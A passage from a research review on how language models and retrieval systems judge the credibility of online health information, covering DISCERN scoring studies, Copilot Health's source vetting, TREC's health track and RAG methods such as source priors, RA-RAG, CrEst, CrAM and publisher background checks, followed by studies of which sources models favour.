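Current language models can score a page against a checklist without labelled examples. An early test on nine texts, *ChatGPT's Ability to Assess Quality and Readability of Online Medical Information*, found that ChatGPT's scores differed significantly from those of three human reviewers on six of DISCERN's 16 questions. ChatGPT gave higher scores than the reviewers on five of those six.

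Studies of newer models disagree sharply. The most encouraging result comes from *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* (Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz, 2026), in which three oncologists and four models rated transcripts of 90 YouTube videos on cancer immunotherapy. The researchers removed the names of channels, speakers and institutions, so raters could judge only what people had said. A transcript counted as adequate if it met the thresholds on at least three of four quality measures, one of them DISCERN. By the oncologists' majority vote, 35 of the 90 transcripts were adequate.

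| Model | Average DISCERN error (points) | Average bias (points) | Inadequate transcripts passed (of 55) | Adequate transcripts failed (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7 | −0.9 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | −0.9 | 7 | 9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 13.6 | +10.9 | 26 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.1 | +13.0 | 43 | 3 |

On average, an oncologist's DISCERN score differed from the mean of the other two by 6.5 points, so ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude were about as close to the panel as its own members were. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, passed nearly half of the inadequate transcripts. Yaslikaya and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use a model for screening should test that model and prompt against local experts, and again after every update. One reason for caution about the good results is that the oncologists tended to give longer videos higher DISCERN scores (a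 correlation of 0.59), so a model that mostly rewarded length would have agreed with them fairly often.

*Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* (Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for 75 websites about type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT gave the sites an average of 58.5 points, while three human raters gave them 42.6. ChatGPT also ranked the sites differently, so subtracting the 16-point difference would not correct its scores. The human raters' rankings correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.92, but ChatGPT's correlated with theirs at only about 0.2.

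The prompt may explain part of the difference. Srinivasan and colleagues gave ChatGPT a web address and asked for a total score out of 80, whereas the prompt in the immunotherapy study set out the criteria and scoring rules. *Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* (2025) also found that scoring guidelines helped. In that comparison, every model gave higher scores than the experts, and agreement ranged from worse than chance to 0.82.

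Blackman et al. tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3 on 42 archived webpages for which other researchers had published human DISCERN scores. Adding DISCERN's own guidance to the prompt and asking each question separately improved agreement with the human scores only modestly. All three models rated poor pages too high and good pages too low. Scores for the same page also varied over ten runs, with the highest and lowest totals 17.5 points apart on average and 43 points apart in the worst case, which is enough to move a page from "very poor" to "excellent".

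Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In *Agreement between artificial intelligence and expert evaluation*, a study of asthma videos, the experts' first independent ratings had an intraclass correlation of only about 0.33, where 1 would mean identical scores, so no model could be expected to match them closely. Unreliable human scores can't explain the diabetes result, though, because the three raters in that study agreed closely.

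How well software applies health criteria seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the checklist it comes from. In *Human vs. AI* (Fappa, Micheli and colleagues, 2025), dietitians and ChatGPT-4.5 rated 177 Greek pages on dieting. They agreed moderately on DISCERN, although ChatGPT rated 22% of the pages excellent and the dietitians 3%. They agreed poorly on a checklist drawn from European obesity guidelines, which required them to decide whether the advice was present and correct. The dietitians' typical score on that checklist was 16.7 out of 100, and ChatGPT's was 50. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to design its own rating system, it included a check for HONcode certification, a scheme that had closed more than two years earlier.

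A similar pattern appears with STROBE, a checklist for reports of observational studies. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), the models agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting. But Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the senior reviewer less often than expected by chance on whether a paper dealt properly with participants who dropped out.

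### Vetting organisations: Copilot Health

Copilot Health is the part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant meant for private health questions. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing Copilot Health* that Microsoft prioritises information from credible health organisations in 50 countries, and that its clinical team verified these organisations using the National Academy of Medicine principles. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah write in *Health Check* that Copilot's health answers draw on thousands of credible sources. Answers link to the pages they cite, and some appear alongside cards by Harvard Health experts.

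Microsoft leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the process. It doesn't name the approved organisations in either of those two articles or on its support page, *About Copilot Health*. None of the three explains how many NAM attributes an organisation must show, how the clinicians treated companies and individuals, how often they repeat the review, or what would get an organisation removed. These gaps matter because the NAM group deliberately set no numerical threshold, so two clinical teams could apply the same principles and produce different lists.

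It is also unclear what "elevating" a source does. The word "prioritizes" on the support page suggests that other sources can still appear, but Microsoft does not say how large the advantage is. Gross and colleagues state that elevating these organisations improved the quality and reliability of answers, but they give no measurement. They also mention an outside certificate for Microsoft's management of AI and a panel of more than 230 physicians who advise on the product, but they don't say that either covers the choice of sources.

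An outsider could collect citations from many answers and infer part of the list. That would not show which organisations the clinicians had considered and rejected.

### How the two routes compare

**Coverage.** Page scoring can in principle assess any page with enough text, even one from an unknown publisher, but it is limited by the checklist it uses. DISCERN is for information about treatments, so it fits a page on ginkgo better than a page on the symptoms of a stroke. Vetting an organisation covers all its pages, including future ones, whatever their subject. It provides no information about the rest of the web, where many of the answers to unusual questions may be.

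Software can rescore a page with little effort whenever the page changes. The scorer also needs maintenance, because keyword lists go out of date and a new version of a language model may give higher scores than the last. Vetting organisations takes people's time. If Microsoft's list held 3,000 organisations, the twice-yearly checks that the NAM group suggested would require 6,000 reviews a year.

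**Small and non-English sources.** A small patient charity may have no accreditation and no one to fill in forms, and a clinical team in another country could easily overlook it. The second NAM committee raised this concern about its own principles. With page scoring, such a charity could earn a good rating from what it writes, but software that looks for named authors, references and a funding page will favour publishers with the staff to supply them. There is little evidence on other languages. ChatGPT rated the Greek pages too generously, but it has done the same with English pages, so the language may not be the cause. Microsoft launched Copilot Health in English in the United States, and its figure of 50 countries does not show how well the list covers any particular language.

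The main weakness of vetting organisations is that a careless or outdated page inherits its publisher's reputation. A page score could flag a hospital page that omits a treatment's risks, but it would be much less likely to detect a false sentence on an otherwise complete page. It could also underrate good hospital pages, which often lose marks for having no byline. Vetting works better for the ginkgo seller, because a clinician reviewing the company would see that it was promoting its own product.

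The two routes could therefore be used to check each other. If a page from an approved organisation scored low, or a page from an organisation that had failed the vetting scored high, that would be a good reason for a person to read it.

### Which criteria software can check

Software can already find most of the features visible on the page: a date, an author's name and degree, a list of references, a statement of ownership, a contact address, or advice to see a doctor. It can usually also detect whether a page mentions risks or discusses more than one treatment. But several of these features are weak evidence that a page is accurate.

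Other criteria need facts from outside the page. The seller's page can't prove that its pharmacist exists and holds a licence, that the company has named all its backers, or that no later review has superseded the one from 2011. A program could look up some of this in professional registers and research databases, but only if it is built to. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes what happens without such checks. Mike Thelwall's team gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that contained disputed claims, and asked it 30 times to rate the quality of each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, and most of the papers received high ratings. Hidden funding is even harder to check, because there may be no public record of it.

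The remaining criteria require medical judgement about whether the explanation of a treatment is right, whether the claimed benefits match the trials, and whether the page expresses as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants. Language models can attempt this. Scimex's *ChatGPT finds nearly all 'complementary healthcare' websites include misinformation* reports that researchers in Britain had ChatGPT-4 look for misleading claims on 725 websites of complementary medicine clinics, and it found some on 97% of them. When the researchers read 23 of the sites themselves, they found an even higher proportion of misinformation. Applying these criteria means checking the claims themselves, so the software needs the medical evidence as well as the page.

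## How can a search or RAG system weigh sources by credibility?

A system that has credibility ratings for pages or publishers still needs a way to use them. Search researchers first studied how to use such ratings to rank results, and their findings help distinguish the benefit of knowing which sources are credible from the benefit of knowing which claims are correct.

### How TREC scored helpful and harmful results

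For the 2021 edition of TREC's health track, which began in 2019, Clarke and colleagues gave teams over a billion English web pages and 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organisers had already used a credible source to label each treatment helpful or unhelpful (ice on a burn is unhelpful). The assessors had time to judge results for only 35 questions, and the organisers left out three of those because the assessors had found no harmful pages for them.

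The assessors did not judge correctness directly. They recorded whether a page was useful, how credible it was, and whether it supported the treatment, discouraged it or stayed neutral. TREC's guidelines told them that they did not need to know the official answer. The organisers later compared each page's position with that answer, so a page in favour of icing burns counted as incorrect even if a hospital had published it. They then put all the useful pages in one order of preference:

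| Page's position | Excellent credibility | Good credibility | Low credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11–12 | 9–10 | 7–8 |
| Neutral | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1–2 |
| Incorrect | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Where a cell has two numbers, the higher one is for pages that address the question directly. Correctness matters most in this scheme. A correct page with low credibility scores 7 or 8, while a neutral page with excellent credibility scores only 5 or 6. Credibility mainly affects the ranking of pages that take the same position.

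The organisers scored each search system against two ideal rankings per question. The first ranked the pages with positive values from the best down, and the second ranked the pages with negative values from the most harmful down. A measure called compatibility gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a system's results resemble each ideal ranking, with the most weight on the top results. A good system scores high against the first ranking and low against the second. CLEF eHealth, a European series of evaluations, has also collected judgements of the credibility, relevance and readability of health pages.

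### What the best search systems did

Seven groups submitted 71 sets of results. The table shows the baseline and four of the most informative entries.

| What the system did | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the words of the question (baseline) | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Reranked keyword results with a language model trained to judge relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| Searched only a collection meant to contain credible health pages | 0.164 | 0.123 |
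| Combined separate rankings for usefulness, support and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| Reranked for relevance and for agreement with the official answer (Vera) | about 0.298 | about 0.040 |

Results from ordinary keyword search were slightly closer to the harmful ranking than to the helpful one. The relevance model retrieved more helpful pages but also more harmful ones. Restricting the search to credible pages improved both scores slightly.

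Some ways of estimating credibility hardly helped. A team from Valencia compared each page with a reference page that met four credibility criteria. Its best combined ranking scored 0.121 for helpful results and 0.103 for harmful ones, compared with 0.117 and 0.104 for its keyword search alone.

Vera did much better than anything else, and even beat results that people had compiled by searching for correct pages themselves. But it had information that an ordinary search engine lacks, because the team rewrote each question to match the official answer before running it. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) explains that Vera takes a health question and its correct answer as input and looks for helpful or harmful documents. Its developers fine-tuned it on TREC's 2019 judgements, and it also achieved the best results in the 2022 track. They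 have separately studied how to infer the correct answer automatically.

Most of Vera's advantage therefore seems to come from knowing which claims are correct. A RAG system could use Vera to find good pages to cite once it knew the answer, but not to find the answer itself. The methods below try to work without knowing the answer, using information about the sources or how much they agree.

### Multiplying relevance by a source prior

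The simplest method for RAG changes only the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give each type of source a prior, a weight set before anyone reads the document, and multiply it by the relevance score:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

sim(q, d) is the similarity between question q and document d, and λ(s) is the prior for the document's source type s. Suppose the builders of the ginkgo assistant set priors of 0.30 for sellers, 0.40 for forums and 0.95 for national health services.

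| Page | Relevance | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement seller | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Forum thread | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| National health service | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The order reverses, so a system that passes on only two pages would now drop the seller and keep the health service.

The researchers' own priors run from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these numbers by hand and don't claim they are the best. The result depends on how a source is classified as much as on the formula. Their list has no category for a company that sells the product it describes. If someone classed the seller's page as an "organization report", it would get a prior of 0.70 and a score of 0.63, almost double the forum's.

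Multiplication can also promote credible pages that barely address the question. A health service page about hearing aids, with a relevance of 0.35, would score 0.33 and rank above both the forum and the seller. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon limit this problem by reranking only the most relevant candidates, taking three times as many as the system needs.

They tested the method on ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten they had written to contain false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. A prior contains no information about a document's topic, so the share must have risen because the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from sources with high priors. On the open web, the opposite can be true, as with the ginkgo seller.

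The effect on false documents was smaller. They took up 16 of the 50 top-five places before reranking and 14 afterwards. For two of the ten questions, they became more common. This is a weak result, given that every false document in the test was accurately labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. The method was even less effective when the researchers gave false documents more respectable labels.

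### A weighted vote among sources

Priors set by hand require someone to classify every source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, which estimates reliability by cross-checking sources against one another. It needs documents grouped by source and a set of test questions, but not the answers.

The model first answers the user's question separately from each source's documents. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing, adds up the weights of the sources behind each group, and picks the group with the highest total:

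ŷ = argmax over u of Σ vᵢ · 1(ŷᵢ = u)

In this formula, vᵢ is the weight of source i, ŷᵢ is the answer based on that source, and the last term is 1 if that answer equals u and 0 otherwise. Suppose a source with a weight of 0.9 indicates that ginkgo has no proven benefit for tinnitus, and three sources with weights of 0.2 each indicate that it works. The first answer scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. With five low-weight sources instead of three, the second answer would score higher, 1.0 to 0.9.

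RA-RAG calculates the weights before it is put to use:

1. Give every source the same weight, and have the model answer each test question from each source's documents.
2. Take a weighted vote on every question and treat the winner as the correct answer.
3. Calculate each source's reliability ŵ, the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Set each source's new weight to v = Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

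The last step widens the gap between reliable and unreliable sources. With ten sources, a reliability of 0.9 becomes a weight of 8, and a reliability of 0.2 becomes a weight of 1. Before this step, five of the unreliable sources could outvote the reliable one. Afterwards, it would take nine.

The model may answer from memory and credit a source for information that the source's documents don't contain. When Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, received only irrelevant documents, it still gave the correct answer 26% of the time. RA-RAG therefore checks each answer against the documents and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", which cut that figure to 4%.

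The main tests used general-knowledge questions and artificial sources. The table shows the share of correct answers on one dataset, Natural Questions, when some of nine sources were right 10% of the time and the rest 90%.

| Unreliable sources | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 of 9 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 7 of 9 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a version given each source's true reliability. It could identify the reliable sources even when most were unreliable, but the test's design made this much easier. The researchers used a language model to write nine wrong answers to each question, and every source that was supposed to be wrong gave one of the nine at random. Two wrong sources would therefore agree only about one time in nine, so agreement was strong evidence that an answer was right.

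Wrong sources on the web often agree because they copy each other, as when several shops may use the same manufacturer's description of a ginkgo capsule. Suppose three such shops give identical answers to ten test questions and get only four right, while two independent sources get all ten right. In the first round, the shops win every disagreement by three votes to two. Their estimated reliability is therefore 1.0, while the independent sources, which match the winning answers on only four questions, get 0.4. The weights become 4 for each shop and 1 for each independent source, and the shops win the next round by 12 to 2. The method has reversed the true reliabilities, and further rounds won't correct this.

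According to Schlichtkrull's *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), Xin Luna Dong and colleagues identified this copying problem in 2009. A system could count nearly identical pages as one source, but it would miss sites that rewrite a borrowed claim in their own words.

Hwang and colleagues also tested their reliability estimates on three real sources: two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. They checked each source's claims against results from Google News. The estimated shares of true claims were 18%, 54% and 66%, compared with 17%, 61% and 74% according to fact-checkers or the researchers' own checks. These are good estimates, but prominent politicians' claims get a lot of news coverage, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are harder because there are fewer references to check against.

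Running the model on every source separately would take a lot of computation, so RA-RAG checks sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the text the model had to process by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Scoring documents by their agreement

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility using only the documents retrieved for one question, with no other information about the sources. The method is a form of weak supervision, which infers labels from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect indicators when there are no hand-labelled data.

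The method assumes that there is an ideal document, which nobody has seen, and that most of the retrieved documents are close to it in meaning. Software turns each document into a vector and measures the squared distance δ between each pair. For three documents i, j and k, the estimated squared distance between document i and the ideal one is:

½ (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

A document's credibility is 1 divided by its distance from the ideal document. Suppose two health service pages are 0.4 apart and a seller's page is 1.0 from each of them. Each health service page is then ½(0.4 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 0.2 from the ideal and gets a credibility of 5. The seller's page is ½(1.0 + 1.0 − 0.4) = 0.8 away and gets 1.25. But if the search had found two sellers' pages and one health service page, with the same distances between them, each seller's page would get 5 and the health service page 1.25.

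The formula works only if the documents differ from the ideal one in unrelated ways, so copied errors are a problem here too. The vectors may also reflect a page's subject more than its position. For example, two pages about ginkgo and tinnitus can use nearly the same words but reach opposite conclusions.

CrEst can pass its scores to the model in two ways. The first changes only the prompt, labelling documents as having low, medium or high credibility. It generates an answer with the scores from each of several vector models, then selects the answer closest to the others. The second reduces the influence of low-scoring documents inside the model, which requires access to its internal workings.

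The researchers tested both versions of CrEst on five question-answering datasets with three open models. With Mistral 7B, the prompt version raised accuracy by between 2 and 7 points on the four datasets with short answers. Results for the other models were mixed. Gemma 7B improved from 43% to 74% on Natural Questions but fell from 27% to 23% on HotpotQA. With Mistral Nemo, a rival method called InstructRAG, which asks the model to reason about each document's relevance, did better than either version of CrEst on all four datasets.

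These datasets test relevance more than credibility, since the bad documents in them usually don't contain the answer. The researchers therefore ran another test in which they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in 20% to 80% of the documents. As the share of altered documents rose, the distances between them became similar to those between the correct documents, and the method became less able to distinguish the two groups.

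Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst can fail if most of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare in practice. It may be more common for health treatments. The results of TREC's keyword search were slightly closer to the harmful ranking than to the helpful one, although those scores don't show what share of the pages were wrong.

### Reducing the model's attention to a document

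Other researchers assume that credibility scores already exist and look for the best way to use them. As a language model writes, it gives each earlier word an attention weight, which controls how much that word affects the next one. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces these weights for words in documents with low credibility scores. This works with open models but not with a commercial model that developers can only reach through a prompt.

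CrAM first rescales the credibility scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

s̄ = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

It then multiplies the attention weights for each document's words by s̄, leaves the weights for the question's words unchanged, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. With the priors from the ginkgo example as scores, s̄ is 0 for the seller, 0.15 for the forum and 1 for the health service, so the selected heads would give no weight to the seller's document.

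This rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring document a 0, even if it is good. Scores of 9, 9 and 8 out of 10 for three hospital pages would become 1, 1 and 0, so the third page would influence those heads no more than a fraudulent page would.

CrAM changes only some of the model's attention heads. To choose them, the researchers gave the model 100 questions, each with a document supporting a wrong answer. They blocked attention to that document in one head at a time and measured how much less likely the wrong answer became, then modified the heads with the largest effects. When they changed all 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B instead, its score on Natural Questions fell from 36.9% to 22.4%.

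In the main test, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one false document written by GPT-3.5. The researchers either supplied ideal scores (10 for each Wikipedia passage and 1 for the false document) or had GPT-3.5 score the documents. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's answers exactly matched the correct answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA.

| Method | Ideal scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
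|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, which ignores the scores | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores written into the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring documents removed | not tested | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

The model scored 64.3% with the four Wikipedia passages alone, so adding one false document lowered its score greatly. A system that used the ideal scores to remove the false document would also get 64.3%, so CrAM with ideal scores was no better than perfect filtering on this dataset. On Natural Questions, it scored 36.9%, compared with 33.1% for perfect filtering. Deng and colleagues suggest that this was because the false documents often mentioned the correct answer while denying it, which gave the model a clue.

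In the more realistic test, which used GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat removing low-scoring documents by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and two datasets, perhaps because removal sometimes discards a good document that the scorer has underrated. But every true document was a Wikipedia passage and every false one was in the style of a news story, so the scorer may have told them apart by style. An automated DISCERN score for a real health page could be much less accurate.

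CrAM also did better than a version of Llama 2 that Pan and colleagues had fine-tuned on credibility labels. Simply putting scores in the prompt helped Llama 3 8B considerably but lowered Llama 2 13B's result on TriviaQA from 28.0% to 23.1%. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might make better use of a score in its prompt.

### Telling the model about the publisher

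A score of 0.30 doesn't show why a source deserves little trust. Schlichtkrull proposed instead giving the model a media background check, which is a short text about a publisher's ownership, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. This resembles the National Academy of Medicine group's advice to describe sources rather than only mark them as credible or not.

The human-written examples come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that has assessed nearly 7,000 media organisations. To write a check for any other publisher, software runs several searches about it, extracts the relevant passages and has a language model add them to a draft. For Natural News, a site known for false health claims, GPT-3.5 wrote that the site makes most of its money from supplements and other products. That would be very useful for judging its advice on supplements such as ginkgo, but the human-written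 check lists online advertising as the site's source of funding.

To see whether the checks improve answers, Schlichtkrull chose 20 questions on controversial subjects or known misinformation, and found two conflicting web pages for each on the first page of Google's results. GPT-4 answered from one web page at a time, with and without a background check written by GPT-3.5. Eleven researchers compared the answers. They preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the answer without it 26 times, and rated the two equally good 29 times. They also rated the answers with checks less misleading, at 1.57 compared with 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study measured the researchers' opinions and did not count how many answers were correct.

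*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, by Ge, Wu and colleagues, reports a larger test that did measure correctness. The researchers took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already assessed, rewrote each as a yes-or-no question, and searched Google for it. For 611 of the questions, GPT-4 judged that some of the top ten pages supported the claim and others contradicted it. These questions form the main part of the ConFact dataset. They are a more realistic test than artificial sources because real publishers wrote the pages.

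The correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. The table therefore gives the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". That program would score about 44 out of 100 on this measure. The publisher information comes from Media Bias/Fact Check where available.

| Use of publisher information | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
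|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove sources with low credibility before ranking | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add a credibility score to the relevance score | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put the background text beside each passage in the prompt | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Background text in the prompt helped both models a little. Using credibility in the ranking made both worse, in contrast to Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's result. Ge and colleagues point out that a credible source does not always have the most relevant evidence, and that reducing a detailed description to one number loses information. A model may also need to see a misleading page to recognise what is wrong with a claim. The two studies also used different formulas, as Ge and colleagues added credibility to relevance instead of multiplying them.

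Media Bias/Fact Check does not cover every publisher, so Ge and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with background checks written by a language model, but this brought no clear advantage. Human judgement was not a dependable substitute either. The study's annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading pages' sources that Media Bias/Fact Check considered unreliable.

Automatically written checks leave out a lot. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) compared them with human-written checks for 200 news outlets. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, reproduced about 30% of the facts in the human-written checks and contradicted 9%. GPT-5-mini reproduced 28% and contradicted about 5%. Letting the models consult a collection of 21,921 web documents about the outlets made little difference, usually adding zero to three percentage points to the share of facts reproduced.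 The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic comparison is imperfect. In Schlichtkrull's earlier work, human-written checks scored only 84% when the same method compared them with themselves.

A background check also depends on web pages whose credibility is uncertain. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that checking those pages would only lead to more pages that need checking. The process has to start from some sources people already trust. For health, these could be organisations that clinicians have vetted.

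Small publishers are especially hard to assess because few people write about them. Nichols and colleagues rated a sample of the automatically written checks by hand. Of the 34 checks on local news outlets, 71% scored at most 1 out of 3 for how informative they were about the outlet's credibility. One model could add little about *The Jackson Sun*, a local newspaper, except that the paper had no public record of failing fact-checks.

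A small patient charity would probably have the same problem. A system should not treat a lack of information as a sign of poor quality, but Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors come close to doing so, with 0.35 for an unknown source and 0.40 for content posted by users.

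## Which sources do models already favour, and where do the preferences come from?

Even if a developer sets no source priors, a retrieval-augmented system will favour some sources, because the language model that reads the passages already does. When two passages contradict each other, the answer usually follows one of them, and researchers can measure whether the source made a difference. Some researchers change the source name attached to a fixed text, and others vary the text under the same names. "Source preference" here means a pattern in a model's answers, without implying that the model wants anything.

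### Relevance mattered more than references

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied the text of web pages and left out their publishers. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the artificial sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and was told to answer using only those two passages. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

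The researchers then rewrote the "yes" passages to see which changes made them more persuasive. As a control, they added the meaningless line "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective did about as well as the control or worse. Adding one opening line stating the question the text addressed raised the win rate substantially.

Because the ginkgo seller's page matches the question so closely, the search step would rank it first, and the model would be more likely to base its answer on that page.

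Wan and colleagues tested models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, that are now several generations old. They also gave the models passages without web addresses or dates, so they could not have detected a preference for particular publishers.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did the opposite experiment, in which only the source changed. They used fictional people, buildings, products and other things, so the models could not know the answers from training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about them, and the tables in each pair differed in a single detail, such as a date of birth. Above each table they put an invented source, which was a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media account. They then asked 13 open models from four families which detail was right.

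Their measure of preference compares the model's probabilities with and without the source names:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here A is the answer in the first table. Suppose a model gives a birth date of 1986 a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when the 1986 table is attributed to a civil registry and the rival table to a social media user. The source preference is then 0.20, or 20 percentage points in favour of the registry. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders, because many models tend to pick the option in a particular position.

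All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven preferred governments and newspapers to people and social media accounts, and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. All the models leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles helped only slightly, which suggests that an author's title may influence models less than the publisher's name.

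The models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when that option was added. Once the tables had sources, only one of the 13 models gave it more than half of the probability on average.

These preferences look sensible for the task, because the two dates of birth were equally plausible and a civil registry is more likely to have the right one than a stranger online. But the tables had no writing style or arguments, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The experiment therefore can't show how much a source's name matters when one page has much better evidence than the other.

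### Saying it twice

The models' order of preference was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues tested one government agency against social media accounts in three ways and measured how much each test changed the models' original preference.

| What supported the social media answer | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 |
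| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.2 |

Showing one account's table twice was enough to make every model favour social media over the government, even though the repetition adds no evidence. Adding a second account had little effect unless the table also appeared twice, although a second account might be independent confirmation and so could reasonably change an answer.

This could easily affect a RAG system that retrieves the same product description from three shops. Warning the model in the prompt not to let repetition influence its choice helped, but in most cases did not restore the original order.

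The researchers therefore tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to give the same probabilities as the teacher, even when a table appeared twice. The training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × KL(teacher, student with repetition)

The teacher always sees only one copy of each table. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer because a table is repeated.

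The student was trained on newspapers and individuals, then tested on governments and social media accounts. The test also used a prompt that told the model to consider credibility. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for the government without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
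| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The method also worked on new kinds of source, which suggests that the student learned something general about repetition. But the researchers tested only one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and they changed the prompt as well as the training. The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, including any bad ones.

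Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that it would have worked in their experiment. On the web, however, it would miss reworded copies, and the system would have to choose which source's copy to keep.

### The same text under different names

Experiments with invented sources can't show whether a model favours real ones such as the BBC or *The Lancet*. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used real names with 12 models from six developers. In one experiment, the model had to choose between two ChatGPT paraphrases of the same recent research paper's title and abstract, each labelled with a different journal or conference.

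Versions labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) won 96% of their comparisons when the paper was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. In a similar experiment with products, Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The preference therefore depends on whether the source suits the subject, which a fixed source prior like the one described earlier would not capture.

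The two versions had the same content, so the label was the only meaningful difference, and choosing NEJM as a tiebreaker did the user no harm. The 96% figure therefore shows that models can match a journal to its field, but not that they would choose a weak NEJM paper over a strong one from elsewhere.

Models can also find a meaningless statement more credible when its supposed speaker matches its subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the physicist more credible, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of 12 combinations of model and prompt format. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still meaningless, ten of the 12 favoured the physicist. The test used only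 two statements of each kind, but the same effect might make pharmacological jargon seem more credible under a pharmacist's name.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the label matters when the content differs. For each of 3,855 news events, they used one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they showed the outlets' names, most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than when the names were hidden. When they swapped the names between articles, the choices largely followed the names. Models were more likely to choose a right-leaning article if it appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

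The preference may also depend on the form of the name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, close to the 50% expected with no preference. A hospital whose web address doesn't resemble its name could presumably lose some of its advantage in the same way.

### Do the preferences follow reliability?

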